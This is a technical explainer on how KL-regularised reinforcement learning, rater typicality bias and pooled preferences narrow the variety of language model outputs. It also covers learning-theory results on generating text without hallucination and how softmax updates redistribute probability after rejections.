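Under the formula, training can also remove errors while keeping variety. Suppose the reference model gives Lisbon 30%, Kyoto 20% and useless answers 50%, and the reward is 1 for either city and 0 for anything else. At β = 0.05, the useless answers almost vanish and the cities end up at about 60% and 40%, the same ratio as before. The objective therefore doesn't force a choice between accuracy and variety when the good answers have equal rewards.

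Under the same formula, every answer with some probability in the reference model keeps some in the optimum, though it may be very little. In the last row of the table, when Lisbon scores higher, Kyoto comes up about once in 33,000 answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes the formula as proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which is true only if collapse means that an answer's probability falls to zero.

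### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that researchers should look at this optimum before blaming the training algorithm. Maximising the objective amounts to matching a target distribution, and if the target is narrow, a perfect algorithm will produce a narrow model. They compare any two answers under the target, which makes Z cancel:

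$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Differences in reward thus affect probability exponentially. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, if two answers were equally likely before training, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Reward models give scores on a continuous scale, so exact ties between good answers should be rare.

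When a checking program gives two correct answers the same reward, training preserves the ratio between their probabilities in the reference model. A correct answer that was rare before training therefore stays rare relative to the other correct answers, even if the penalty is weakened. When a rare answer scores higher than a common one, some value of β makes them equally likely. In one of their examples, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while the rare answer has a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Above that value the common answer is more likely, and below it the rare one is. Other pairs of answers have different balance points, so no single β can balance them all.

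The title's phrase "designed to mode collapse" fits unequal rewards better than equal ones, because the objective itself creates the concentration when rewards differ. When rewards are tied, it preserves the reference model's existing imbalance, and a 60–40 split is too mild to call a collapse.

Another common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that direction has the expected effect only when the approximating distribution is too simple for its target. The usual penalty is a reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's own answers. It heavily penalises producing what the target rarely produces, but only lightly penalises leaving something out, so textbooks call it "mode-seeking". Forward KL averages over the target's outputs and penalises omissions, so they call it "mass-covering". A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two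 peaks fits one peak under reverse KL and stretches over both under forward KL. A flexible approximation reproduces both peaks in either direction.

Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward KL penalty changes the target to βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the two cities with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.05, the split is then 0.85 to 0.15 instead of 0.92 to 0.08. At β = 0.001, Lisbon still gets 99.6% of the probability. Forward KL therefore slows the concentration but doesn't stop it, and answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio under both penalties.

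Their correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. It sets a reward threshold for good answers and uses the one most likely under the reference model as the anchor. Every good answer then receives the anchor's reward plus β log(π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(answer)). With Lisbon as the anchor and β = 0.05, Kyoto's reward is Lisbon's plus 0.05 × log 1.5, or about 0.02, and the target becomes an even split between the two.

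The researchers tested MARA on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, by asking it to produce either 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned the same reward of 1 if correctly formatted. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs reached a nearly even split and still learned the format.

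Results on real chat requests were more modest. Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training, 3.96 after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and 4.14 and 4.62 with the two versions of MARA. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the larger gain stands out, and GRPO had reduced variety very little. Embedding diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193 with GRPO and was no higher with MARA. MARA's gains may be limited partly because it equalises the probabilities of strings rather than ideas. If the good answers include fifty ways to recommend Lisbon and five to recommend Kyoto, a model that gives each answer equally often will still recommend Lisbon ten times as often as Kyoto.

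### Raters favour familiar text

The objective turns small reward gaps into large differences in probability. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace some of these gaps to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer text that sounds familiar. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge statements more likely to be true when they are easy to read.

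The paper models the reward as

$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where R_true is the answer's real merit and α the strength of the bias. The base model's log-probability serves as the measure of familiarity, since the model learned from a huge amount of ordinary text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

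If Lisbon and Kyoto are equally good answers, α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 3. The shares become proportional to 0.60³ and 0.40³, which gives Lisbon 0.77 and Kyoto 0.23. If the raters had no bias, the shares would have stayed at 0.60 and 0.40.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both answers had the same score for correctness. They checked whether raters found the more familiar answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 when they measured familiarity with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its difference in familiarity from the other answer was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. The effect shrank only a little when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

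They also tested five base models, which had not yet been trained on preferences, on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. One of the datasets contained GPT-4's judgements instead of people's, and the models favoured the preferred answers there too.

The agreement rates are weak evidence of bias, because a good answer may also be a likely one. The HelpSteer comparison, which matches answers on correctness, is better evidence, but those answers can still differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may be both more helpful and more probable. The fitted α also can't be put directly into the formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens and β = 0.05, converting α first gives an exponent of about 1.06,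 whereas inserting 0.57 unconverted gives 12.4. At β = 0.001 the converted exponent is about 3.9, so the bias could still matter a great deal under a weak penalty.

### Recovering variety with a prompt

Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. The researchers compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a list without probabilities. They collected 30 texts per topic and averaged the results over several commercial and open models. The diversity scores below are percentages based on embedding distance.

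| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Quality, as scored by a language model, fell by one to three points out of 100 compared with asking for one answer at a time. Larger models gained more variety than smaller ones. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that the method recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

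Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list. For jokes, the list accounts for 28.8 of the 32.5 points. Human raters also saw little further gain from the probabilities, rating variety at 1.83 out of 4 with neither, 2.93 with a list, and 3.01 with a list and probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used two prompt formats to measure how many of the possible answers to simple questions a model covered when asked for all of them. For lists of up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, adding probabilities lowered coverage from 89.8% to 84.3% in one format and raised it from 68.1% to 68.6% in the other. The choice of format affected coverage much more than the probabilities did.

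The prompting result is compatible with the evidence from Olmo 3 that the loss of variety is mostly in the weights. A prompt changes no weights, so any variety it brings out must still be there. Post-training can make a model give the same joke almost every time it is asked for one, while the same model still writes five different jokes when asked for five. In their theory, Zhang and colleagues assume that the model remains collapsed under the new prompt and returns the same list every time, with all the variety inside the list. To prove that such a list can reproduce the base model's distribution, they also assume that the model states the right probabilities.

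Average distance between texts cannot rule out this kind of repetition. If a model returned the same five jokes in each of six calls, 360 of the 435 pairs would still contain two different jokes, and the average distance would be only about 17% lower than among the five jokes alone. A user who asks once would get five different jokes, but a thousand users might all get the same five.

Prompting also can't recover answers that training has removed. Dierking and colleagues found that models trained long enough on one side of a value question stopped choosing the other side, even when told to choose it. Lists of jokes suggest that ordinary post-training usually doesn't go nearly that far, at least for humor.

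### One reward for people who disagree

Reward gaps can also arise without any bias, because people have different tastes. Suppose 100 people compare Lisbon with Kyoto and 55 prefer Lisbon. RLHF usually fits one score per answer for everyone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that matches a 55–45 split is log(55/45), or about 0.20. With β = 0.05, this gap multiplies Lisbon's odds by about e^(0.20/0.05), or 55. If the reference model recommends the two cities equally often, the trained model recommends Lisbon 98% of the time, even though 45 of the 100 people prefer Kyoto.

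In general, training raises the 55:45 odds to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the model would reproduce the raters' split, and any smaller β exaggerates the majority. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, since that would only make the estimate of 55% more precise. Dierking and colleagues describe the same amplification of slight majorities when developers pool judgements from a whole population.

Exaggerating the majority is useful when people disagree because some of them are mistaken. If 55 raters think the capital of Portugal is Lisbon and 45 think it is Porto, a model that answers "Lisbon" 98% of the time is better than one that reproduces the split. But a comparison records only which answer won, so training treats minority tastes the same as minority errors.

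### Where training ends up

In the 1-or-2 experiment, both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum kept the base model's ratio between them. The base model favoured 1, yet some runs ended up producing only 2. The optimum can't explain those runs, so the cause must be something that happened during training.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism. In on-policy training, a common answer appears more often in each batch and so receives more updates. For a simplified model that chooses among whole answers, trained without a KL penalty, they derive

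$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

where p_i is the probability of answer i and A_i its advantage, the reward minus the model's current average reward.

In the earlier model, Lisbon starts at 0.30, Kyoto at 0.20 and useless answers at 0.50. The average reward is 0.5, so each city has an advantage of 0.5. Lisbon's term in the equation is 0.15 and Kyoto's is 0.10, so Lisbon's lead grows even though both cities earn the same reward. By the time useless answers fall to 1%, Lisbon is at 0.82 and Kyoto at 0.17. The KL-penalised optimum for the same starting point was 0.60 to 0.40. Without a penalty, all splits between the two cities earn the same reward, so nothing corrects the drift.

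Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling this collapse unavoidable even with a KL penalty. If every answer earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and their equation gives no drift. A KL penalty also pulls the model back towards the reference ratio, though only weakly when β is small. Chance also matters in real training, because each batch is a limited sample. A run that drew more 2s early on could have reinforced them until the 1s disappeared.

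A model's limited capacity may also concentrate its answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the target distribution exactly. For example, training might be able to reach either a broad model that is right 95% of the time with a KL divergence of 0.5, or a narrow one that is right 99% of the time with a divergence of 3. The narrow model has the higher objective whenever β is below 0.016. The paper calls this effect a qualitative prediction. The direction of the KL divergence also regains some importance here, because reverse KL does favour a single peak when the model is too limited to match several.

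### A possible benefit of concentration

Concentration may help a model write long answers. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with their RLHF versions. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting text from nine collections, ranging from web pages to conversations with assistants. They remained worse even after the researchers fine-tuned both versions on the collection being tested, so some of what RLHF changed was hard to reverse.

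The RLHF models gave the most likely next token in their own writing a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues then drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, adjusting the sampling so that both kinds of model had similar n-gram diversity overall. The RLHF models still repeated long passages across answers, often in the same order, with more varied text in between. The most common 10-gram for a prompt appeared in 60% of the answers on average.

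They suggest that these repeated passages, which they call anchor spans, work as an outline. A model can prepare for later text only if that text is roughly predictable. As evidence, they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. It predicted the RLHF model's own text more accurately than the base model's. However, repetitive text is also easier to predict, and three tokens is a short distance for a plan, so the benefit for long answers remains a hypothesis.

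Even if the hypothesis is right, a model could still give different answers to two users who ask the same question. It could pick one of several outlines at random and then follow it closely, which would make the text predictable after the opening.

### Telling the causes apart

A developer with the reference model, the reward model and the trained model could test how much of the concentration the objective explains. For many pairs of answers to the same prompt, they would plot the change in the log of the pair's probability ratio during training against the difference in the two rewards. If training reached the optimum, the points would lie on a straight line through the origin with slope 1/β. Pairs with equal rewards are especially informative, because any change in their ratio must come from imperfect optimisation. The developer could also repeat the training with different random seeds.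 The target distribution is the same for every seed, so it cannot explain why the resulting models favour different answers.

That plot would not isolate the effect of the raters' bias, because the reward already includes it. Doing so would require training two models with the same β and number of comparisons, one on ordinary pairs and one on pairs whose chosen and rejected answers are equally familiar. If the second model kept more variety, typicality bias would be responsible for the difference. A similar experiment could vary how much the raters disagree while keeping the answers' familiarity fixed.

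The existing evidence is less direct. The 1-or-2 experiment shows that a model can collapse without human raters, since a program awarded the rewards, but it doesn't show that the objective was the cause. MARA's success there doesn't show this either, because a bonus for rare answers both changes the target and counteracts the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe. In RLHF, the share of the sharpening that comes from the raters also depends on the penalty the developer chose. Because the exponent is 1 + α/β, halving β doubles the extra sharpening from the same biased ratings.

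## Can a model avoid both error and narrowness if it never sees a wrong example?

A developer could change all the causes of concentration considered so far: the rewards, the raters and the way training proceeds. Some learning theorists study whether some conflict between accuracy and variety would remain even for an ideal learner with unlimited memory and computing time. The answer depends largely on whether the learner ever sees examples of errors.

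### Identifying a set and generating from it

The theory goes back to E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 studied how a learner could work out a language from example sentences. His model starts from a possibly infinite list of candidate sets of strings, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. One candidate, K, is the valid set. The learner is given the list but not told which candidate is K. An adversary shows the learner strings from K one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every string in K.

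After each example, the learner names a candidate. It identifies K "in the limit" if it names K every time from some point on, though it doesn't have to know when it has reached that point. Gold and later Dana Angluin found that no learner can do this for most interesting infinite lists of candidates, including the list of all regular languages, which very simple pattern-matching programs can recognise.

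Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set an easier goal than identification. Their learner only has to produce strings it has not been shown, and it succeeds if all of them belong to K from some point on. If K is the set of true statements, a learner that succeeds eventually stops hallucinating. They proved that some learner succeeds for every numbered list, including all those for which identification is impossible.

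Their learner keeps a chain of candidates, each contained in the one before, that all fit the examples so far, and it generates from the last one. K eventually enters the chain and stays there. The last candidate is then either K or a subset of K, so everything the learner produces is valid. But the last candidate can be much smaller than K, and it may keep shrinking as more examples arrive.

To make this precise, let S_n be the first n examples and G_n the set of strings the learner can produce after seeing them. The two goals are

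$$\text{consistency: } G_n \subseteq K \setminus S_n \qquad\qquad \text{breadth: } G_n \supseteq K \setminus S_n$$

where K \ S_n is the part of K that the learner has not yet seen. A learner that achieves both from some point on can produce every unseen valid string and nothing else. Kalavasis and colleagues note that letting the learner repeat its examples changes none of their results on breadth, so the example below allows it.

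### All the natural numbers, or all but one

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives an example in which K is either the full set of natural numbers or that set with one number missing. If the learner has seen a million numbers but not 7, either 7 is invalid or the adversary is holding it back. The same is true of every other unseen number, so no finite number of valid examples is enough to determine K.

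That does not yet rule out identification, because the learner may change its guess many times before settling. But the adversary can stop it from ever settling on the correct set. The adversary first shows every number except 7, in order. If it continued forever, K would be "all but 7", so a successful learner must name that set at some point. Once the learner does, the adversary shows 7 and starts holding back a number it has not shown yet, say 1,000. The learner must eventually name "all but 1,000", and the adversary then shows 1,000 and holds back another number. If this repeats forever, the learner sees every number, so K is the full set, but the learner has named a wrong set infinitely many times.

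One number labelled invalid removes the difficulty. If someone tells the learner that 7 is invalid, only one candidate for K is left. If K is the full set, no number is invalid, but the learner can name the full set until it sees a number labelled invalid.

Without labels, a cautious learner can still come close to avoiding both error and narrowness. Suppose that after n examples, its output includes every number except the unseen numbers up to n. If 7 is invalid, the learner might produce it early on, but never after the seventh example. It always excludes at most n numbers, so it misses only finitely many valid ones.

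The learner's output may never settle, however. Suppose K is the full set and the examples arrive in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on. The learner withholds 1 after the first example, nothing after the second, 3 after the third, and nothing again after the fourth. It makes no errors and never misses more than one number, but it keeps changing which numbers it withholds.

### Why breadth would require identification

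Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this difficulty is general. They worked mainly with examples drawn at random from a distribution that gives every string in K a positive probability. If a list is not identifiable, no generator in a large class can achieve both consistency and breadth on it with a probability of failure that falls to zero as the number of examples grows. If only consistency is required, then for any numbered list some generator fails with probability at most Ce^(−cn) after n examples, where C and c are positive constants that depend on the distribution.

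Random examples don't help with breadth, because a learner that doesn't know the probabilities can't tell a rare valid string from an invalid one. In the number example, if 7 is valid but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each draw, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in the first thousand examples.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a generator achieved both goals. From some point on, the strings it could produce, together with the examples, would make up exactly K. We could then tell whether 7 is valid by checking whether the generator could produce it or it had already appeared among the examples. These checks would also label invalid strings, which the training data did not do. We could then identify K by comparing the labels with each candidate on the list, which is impossible when the list is not identifiable.

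This argument requires a way to check whether the generator could produce a given string. No method can check this for every possible program, but it is straightforward for a next-token generator, which can produce a string exactly when each token has a probability above zero given the tokens before it. The result therefore covers large language models, including ones that use a code interpreter between tokens, if the computation before each token is finite.

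*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) later proved the impossibility for every generator, without needing the check. It showed that exact breadth is possible if and only if the list satisfies a condition that Angluin had found for identification. Every candidate L must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of strings from L that is not contained in any candidate that is a proper subset of L. In the number example, the full set has no tell-tale, because for any finite set of numbers, some candidate contains all of them but leaves out another number.

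A finite list of candidates always satisfies the condition. If the only candidates are the cities in Portugal and the cities in the Iberian Peninsula, the learner can name the Portuguese set until it sees a Spanish city, without ever being told that Seville is wrong. But in the number example, the full set has infinitely many slightly smaller rivals, so the learner can never finish ruling them out.

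The new proof uses only one property of exact breadth, that the same output cannot achieve it for two different candidates, so it also applies to other goals with that property. For example, on a list that is not identifiable, no generator can guarantee a lower hallucination rate when measured against K than against every other candidate.

### Missing a little or missing a lot

The cautious learner achieves approximate breadth on the number list, meaning that it is consistent and misses only finitely many valid strings. In their later paper, Kalavasis and colleagues show exactly when this is possible. The list of candidates must satisfy a weaker form of Angluin's condition, under which a smaller candidate may contain the tell-tale of L if it lacks only finitely many of L's strings. The number list meets this condition because each smaller candidate lacks just one of L's strings.

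Other simple lists fail. Suppose K is either the set of all integers or the set of all integers from some starting point upwards. If the smallest example so far is −50, everything below −50 might be invalid. A learner that never outputs an integer below its smallest example makes no errors, but if K is the set of all integers, it always misses infinitely many valid integers. The collection of regular languages also fails the weaker condition.

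Kalavasis and colleagues also show that if the output must eventually stop changing, approximate breadth becomes as hard as exact breadth. Allowing some errors does not solve the problem either. In their earlier paper, they allow a generator to make errors and omissions, as long as it has fewer in total when measured against K than against any other candidate. If the list is not identifiable, no next-token generator whose output eventually stops changing can meet even this standard.

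When Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can check which candidates contain which others, it achieves the best outcome that the list allows: exact breadth, approximate breadth or consistency alone. It does not need to be told which kind of list it has.

Approximate breadth can still be of little use in practice. A model that could produce every valid answer longer than 1,000 tokens but no shorter ones would meet the definition, because there are only finitely many strings of up to 1,000 tokens. A generator can also fail the definition while covering much of K.

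Density better shows how much of K a generator misses. It is the share of the first m strings of K, listed in a fixed order, that the generator covers as m grows. For the integers in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, a generator that covers everything from −50 up has a density of one half, although it misses infinitely many numbers. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei designed an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a non-trivial fraction of K. So although perfect breadth is impossible, a generator can eventually avoid errors without becoming severely narrow.

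All these results assume that the learner eventually sees every valid string, which no training corpus provides. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Language Generation and Identification from Partial Enumeration*, study an adversary that shows only part of K, and determine when a learner can eventually produce sets that include all of that part and nothing outside K. A learner can usually still produce valid strings despite such gaps. Charikar and Pabbaraju showed that for every numbered list, some generator needs a number of examples that depends on K but not on their order. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, proved that a generator of this kind still works if the adversary leaves out infinitely many valid strings, as long as it shows infinitely many others. But if the adversary may omit valid numbers, a learner that has never seen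 7 has even less reason to think it valid, so breadth suffers more than validity.

The results also concern which strings a generator can produce, not how often it produces them. An ordinary language model gives almost every string some probability, so by these definitions it has full breadth and always counts as hallucinating. A model that gives one false statement a probability of 10⁻³⁰ fails in the same way as one that produces false statements half the time.

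Kalavasis and colleagues ask, as a more practical open problem, how much of K's probability a generator must miss if it is allowed to hallucinate at a given rate. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with small GPT models trained on artificial grammars as a sign that models can combine imperfect consistency with imperfect breadth.

### Facts that appear only once

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2024) did put a number on the hallucination rate, for models that are calibrated. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the strings to which it gives probability p make up a share p of the true distribution. As Kalavasis and colleagues restate the result, under certain assumptions about the facts and the training data,

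$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \hat{R} - \text{Mis} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here R̂ is the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, Mis is the model's miscalibration, and n is the number of training examples.

R̂ indicates how much is missing from the data. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. A calibrated model still assigns some probability to these unseen birthdays, but it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false. With a million examples and 20% of facts appearing once, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate of at least 0.20 − 0.001, or 19.9%.

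If Mis rises to 0.15, the bound falls to 4.9%. A model can become less calibrated by giving no probability to claims about rare facts, whether true or false. A model that only ever says what it is or where Lisbon is would be badly miscalibrated, and the bound wouldn't limit its accuracy. The bound therefore allows a developer to reduce hallucination by reducing variety, though it doesn't imply that every reduction must happen this way. It also applies only to what a model learns from n valid examples, so it doesn't account for extra information about which statements are false.

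### What labels for invalid strings add

Gold also studied learners that see invalid strings. Here the adversary goes through all possible strings and correctly labels each one valid or invalid. He showed that a learner can then identify K from any numbered list of candidates by naming the first one that agrees with every label so far.

Each wrong candidate listed before K differs from K on at least one string. Once the learner sees that string's label, it permanently discards the candidate. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so the learner eventually reaches K and stays there. It can then produce every string in K and no others. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the probability of failure again falls exponentially with the number of examples.

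Their suggestion about post-training feedback rests on this result. They are right to put it cautiously, since Gold's method uses correct labels that eventually cover every string. Other work has examined how much of this a learner can do without.

In one version, introduced by Charikar and Pabbaraju, the learner sees valid examples and may also ask at each step whether a string of its choice is valid. Bai and colleagues proved that with unlimited questions, a learner can identify K from any numbered list. If it can ask only finitely many, the questions don't improve its ability to generate valid strings.

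This is consistent with the number example, where a single invalid label is enough because it identifies the missing number. A learner that asks questions has to find that number itself. If it asks about 1,000 numbers and all are valid, it still can't identify the missing one, which could be any of the rest. A few questions can save time, though. Charikar and Pabbaraju describe a collection whose sets fall into an "even" and an "odd" category, and the learner needs only one question to find out which category K belongs to.

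*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements. A generator is stable if its output set eventually stops changing and contains only valid strings. It is certifiable if it can also determine from its observations that its current output is valid. A developer would want to know this before releasing a model. The table applies these requirements and the earlier ones to the number list.

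| What the learner achieves | Valid examples only | Valid examples and unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually makes no errors | Yes | Yes |
| Misses only finitely many valid numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Settles on one valid output set | No | Yes |
| Eventually misses no valid numbers | No | Yes |
| Always finds out that its output is safe | No | No |

Without questions, the output cannot settle even if the learner gives up on breadth. Any infinite output set contains numbers the learner has not seen, and the adversary can hold one of them back until the learner drops it. This happens because the list includes the full set. If every candidate were missing exactly one number, the learner could leave out the smallest number it had not seen and would eventually settle on the right set.

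The last row stays "No" because K may be the full set. In that case, every answer the learner receives is "valid", and any number it has not asked about could still be the invalid one. If K lacks 7, the learner finds out when it asks about 7 and can be certain from then on. So questions can reveal an error, but on this list no finite number of them can rule one out.

The method that Mansouri and colleagues use to make the output settle also shows a limit of rejection feedback. The learner goes through a list of infinite sets and generates from the first one that contains no string labelled invalid. Suppose "all but 1" comes first and the full set second, and K is the full set. The learner starts with "all but 1" and stays there forever because nothing in that set is ever rejected. It makes no errors, but it never produces 1.

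No rejection could correct this mistake, because the learner has left out a valid string. It would have to learn that 1 is valid, either from an example or from an answer to a question. Gold's method corrects such omissions because it discards candidates that lack a valid string as well as those that contain an invalid one. Even an ideal learner therefore needs strings labeled valid, as well as strings labeled invalid, to achieve breadth.

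### From the theorem to real rejections

The positive result proves that information about invalid strings can remove an obstacle that remains when a model sees only valid examples. It does not show that preference training or reinforcement learning provides that information, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

Real labels are sometimes wrong. Bai and colleagues found collections from which a learner can generate valid strings if all its examples are correct, but no learner can if even one is false. Their collections may be too large to arrange in a numbered list, so this result doesn't carry over to the lists that Gold and Kalavasis and colleagues consider. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (*Language Generation with Feedback*, 2026) found that where a learner can generate with feedback, it still can if an adversary corrupts the examples without limit and the feedback a finite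 number of times.

These results are about validity, and breadth is easier to damage, at least for Gold's method. If K is the full set and a labeller wrongly marks 7 invalid, the learner will never output 7 again. If K lacks 7 and the labeller wrongly marks it valid, the learner will keep outputting it. If the labeller marks two numbers invalid, every candidate on the list will contradict the labels, and the learner will have none left to choose.

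Repeated labelling reduces this problem when labellers' mistakes are independent. If each labeller is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of nine about 2%. But repeated labelling doesn't help with misconceptions that most labellers share, which are among the errors a developer would most want to remove.

Comparisons may not contain the needed information at all. Suppose raters compare every pair of numbers, always prefer a valid number to an invalid one, and otherwise follow their tastes. The number 7 loses every comparison if it is invalid, but also if it is valid and the raters like it least. The comparisons can be identical in both cases, so even with infinitely many correct comparisons, a learner could not tell whether 7 is invalid or merely unpopular. It would need other evidence, such as an example in which 7 appears. Marking each number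 right or wrong avoids this ambiguity if the marks are accurate.

In on-policy training, a model gets labels only for the strings it generates, whereas the theorem assumes that every string is eventually labeled. Hanneke and colleagues study a related setting, in which the learner finds out at each step whether the string it just produced was a mistake. For a real model, whether a mistake gets labeled depends largely on how often the model makes it. A false answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 samples, in which case nobody can reject it.

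True answers can go unlabelled for the same reason. If a model has almost stopped recommending Braga, raters will rarely get to label Braga as a good answer. Feedback on the model's own outputs can therefore leave the model narrow even when every label is correct. Answers written by people or other models can fill some of these gaps, but only if someone thinks to include them.

Finally, developers train on a finite number of examples, so they never reach the limit. The impossibility theorem does not strictly apply to deployed models, because their maximum output length makes the number of possible answers finite, but that number is still far too large for any dataset to cover. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens. Nobody will have judged almost any of a model's outputs, so its accuracy and variety both depend on how it generalizes from the few judgements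 it has.

For Gold's learner, that inference is exact. A label removes only the candidates that contradict it, so the learner can rule out 7 and still output 8. A neural network doesn't guarantee this because its outputs share weights, and training it against 7 can also make 8 less likely.

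## What happens to the other answers when a rejected one is pushed down?

Any probability that a rejected answer loses must go to other answers. Where it goes depends on the softmax at the end of the network and the shared weights before it. The effect of the softmax alone is simple enough to calculate by hand.

### One rejection among three cities

Suppose a model has written "A city worth visiting is" and gives the next token a probability of 0.6 for Lisbon, 0.3 for Kyoto and 0.1 for Lima. Each option i has a score z_i, and its probability is

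$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The log-probability of an option y is therefore z_y minus the logarithm of the sum. Its derivative is 1 − p_y with respect to y's own score and −p_i with respect to any other score. A rejection moves every score in the opposite direction, with step size η:

$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad\qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

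The rejected option's score falls, and every other option's score rises in proportion to that option's probability. With a step size of η = 1, rejecting Lima lowers its score by 0.9 and raises Lisbon's by 0.6 and Kyoto's by 0.3. Multiplying each probability by e raised to the change in score gives 1.09 for Lisbon, 0.40 for Kyoto and 0.04 for Lima, and dividing by their sum gives the new probabilities. A step size of 1 is much larger than in real training, but it makes the effect easy to see.

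| Rejected option | Lisbon | Kyoto | Lima | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Lisbon | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Kyoto | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Lima | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Atlantis, with a probability near zero | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

Rejecting Lisbon makes the answers more varied, while every other rejection in the table makes them less varied. When a rater rejects Lima, Kyoto also becomes less likely, although nobody judged it. Rejecting Atlantis frees almost no probability because the model almost never said it, but Lisbon still gains 8 points, all from Kyoto and Lima.

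An option gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average score does. For a small step that rejects y, this means that another option i gains only if

$$p_i + p_y > \sum_j p_j^2$$

The right-hand side is the chance that two independent draws give the same answer, here 0.46. Kyoto and Lima have a combined probability of 0.40, which is below 0.46, so Kyoto loses probability when Lima is rejected. The most likely of the remaining options always meets the condition. If the model is spread evenly over 50 cities, the right-hand side is 0.02 and every remaining city gains. If one city has 95%, the right-hand side is at least 0.90, and rejecting any other city raises only the favourite's probability.

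Repeated rejections also keep changing an answer's score after the answer has become very unlikely. Each training step changes the score by η(1 − p), where p is the answer's probability. This change shrinks to zero when training raises an example answer towards certainty, but grows towards η when training pushes an answer's probability towards zero. Five rejections of Atlantis in a row would take Lisbon from 60% to 97% and leave Kyoto with 2.6% and Lima with 0.4%.

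How rejecting a false statement affects variety depends on how likely the model was to make it. If a misconception is the model's most common answer, rejecting it spreads probability over the alternatives, some of which may also be false. If a false answer is already rare, rejecting it mostly makes the most common answer more likely and other true answers less likely.

### When entropy rises and when it falls

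The table follows a general rule. If training changes the scores by small amounts Δz_i, the change in entropy is

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log p_i,\ \Delta z_i\big)$$

where the covariance weights each option by its probability. It is positive, and entropy falls, when the options that were already likely receive the larger increases in score. For rejecting Lima the rule predicts a change of −0.24, against an actual −0.21. For rejecting Lisbon it predicts +0.13, against +0.08. The predictions are a little off because the steps are large.

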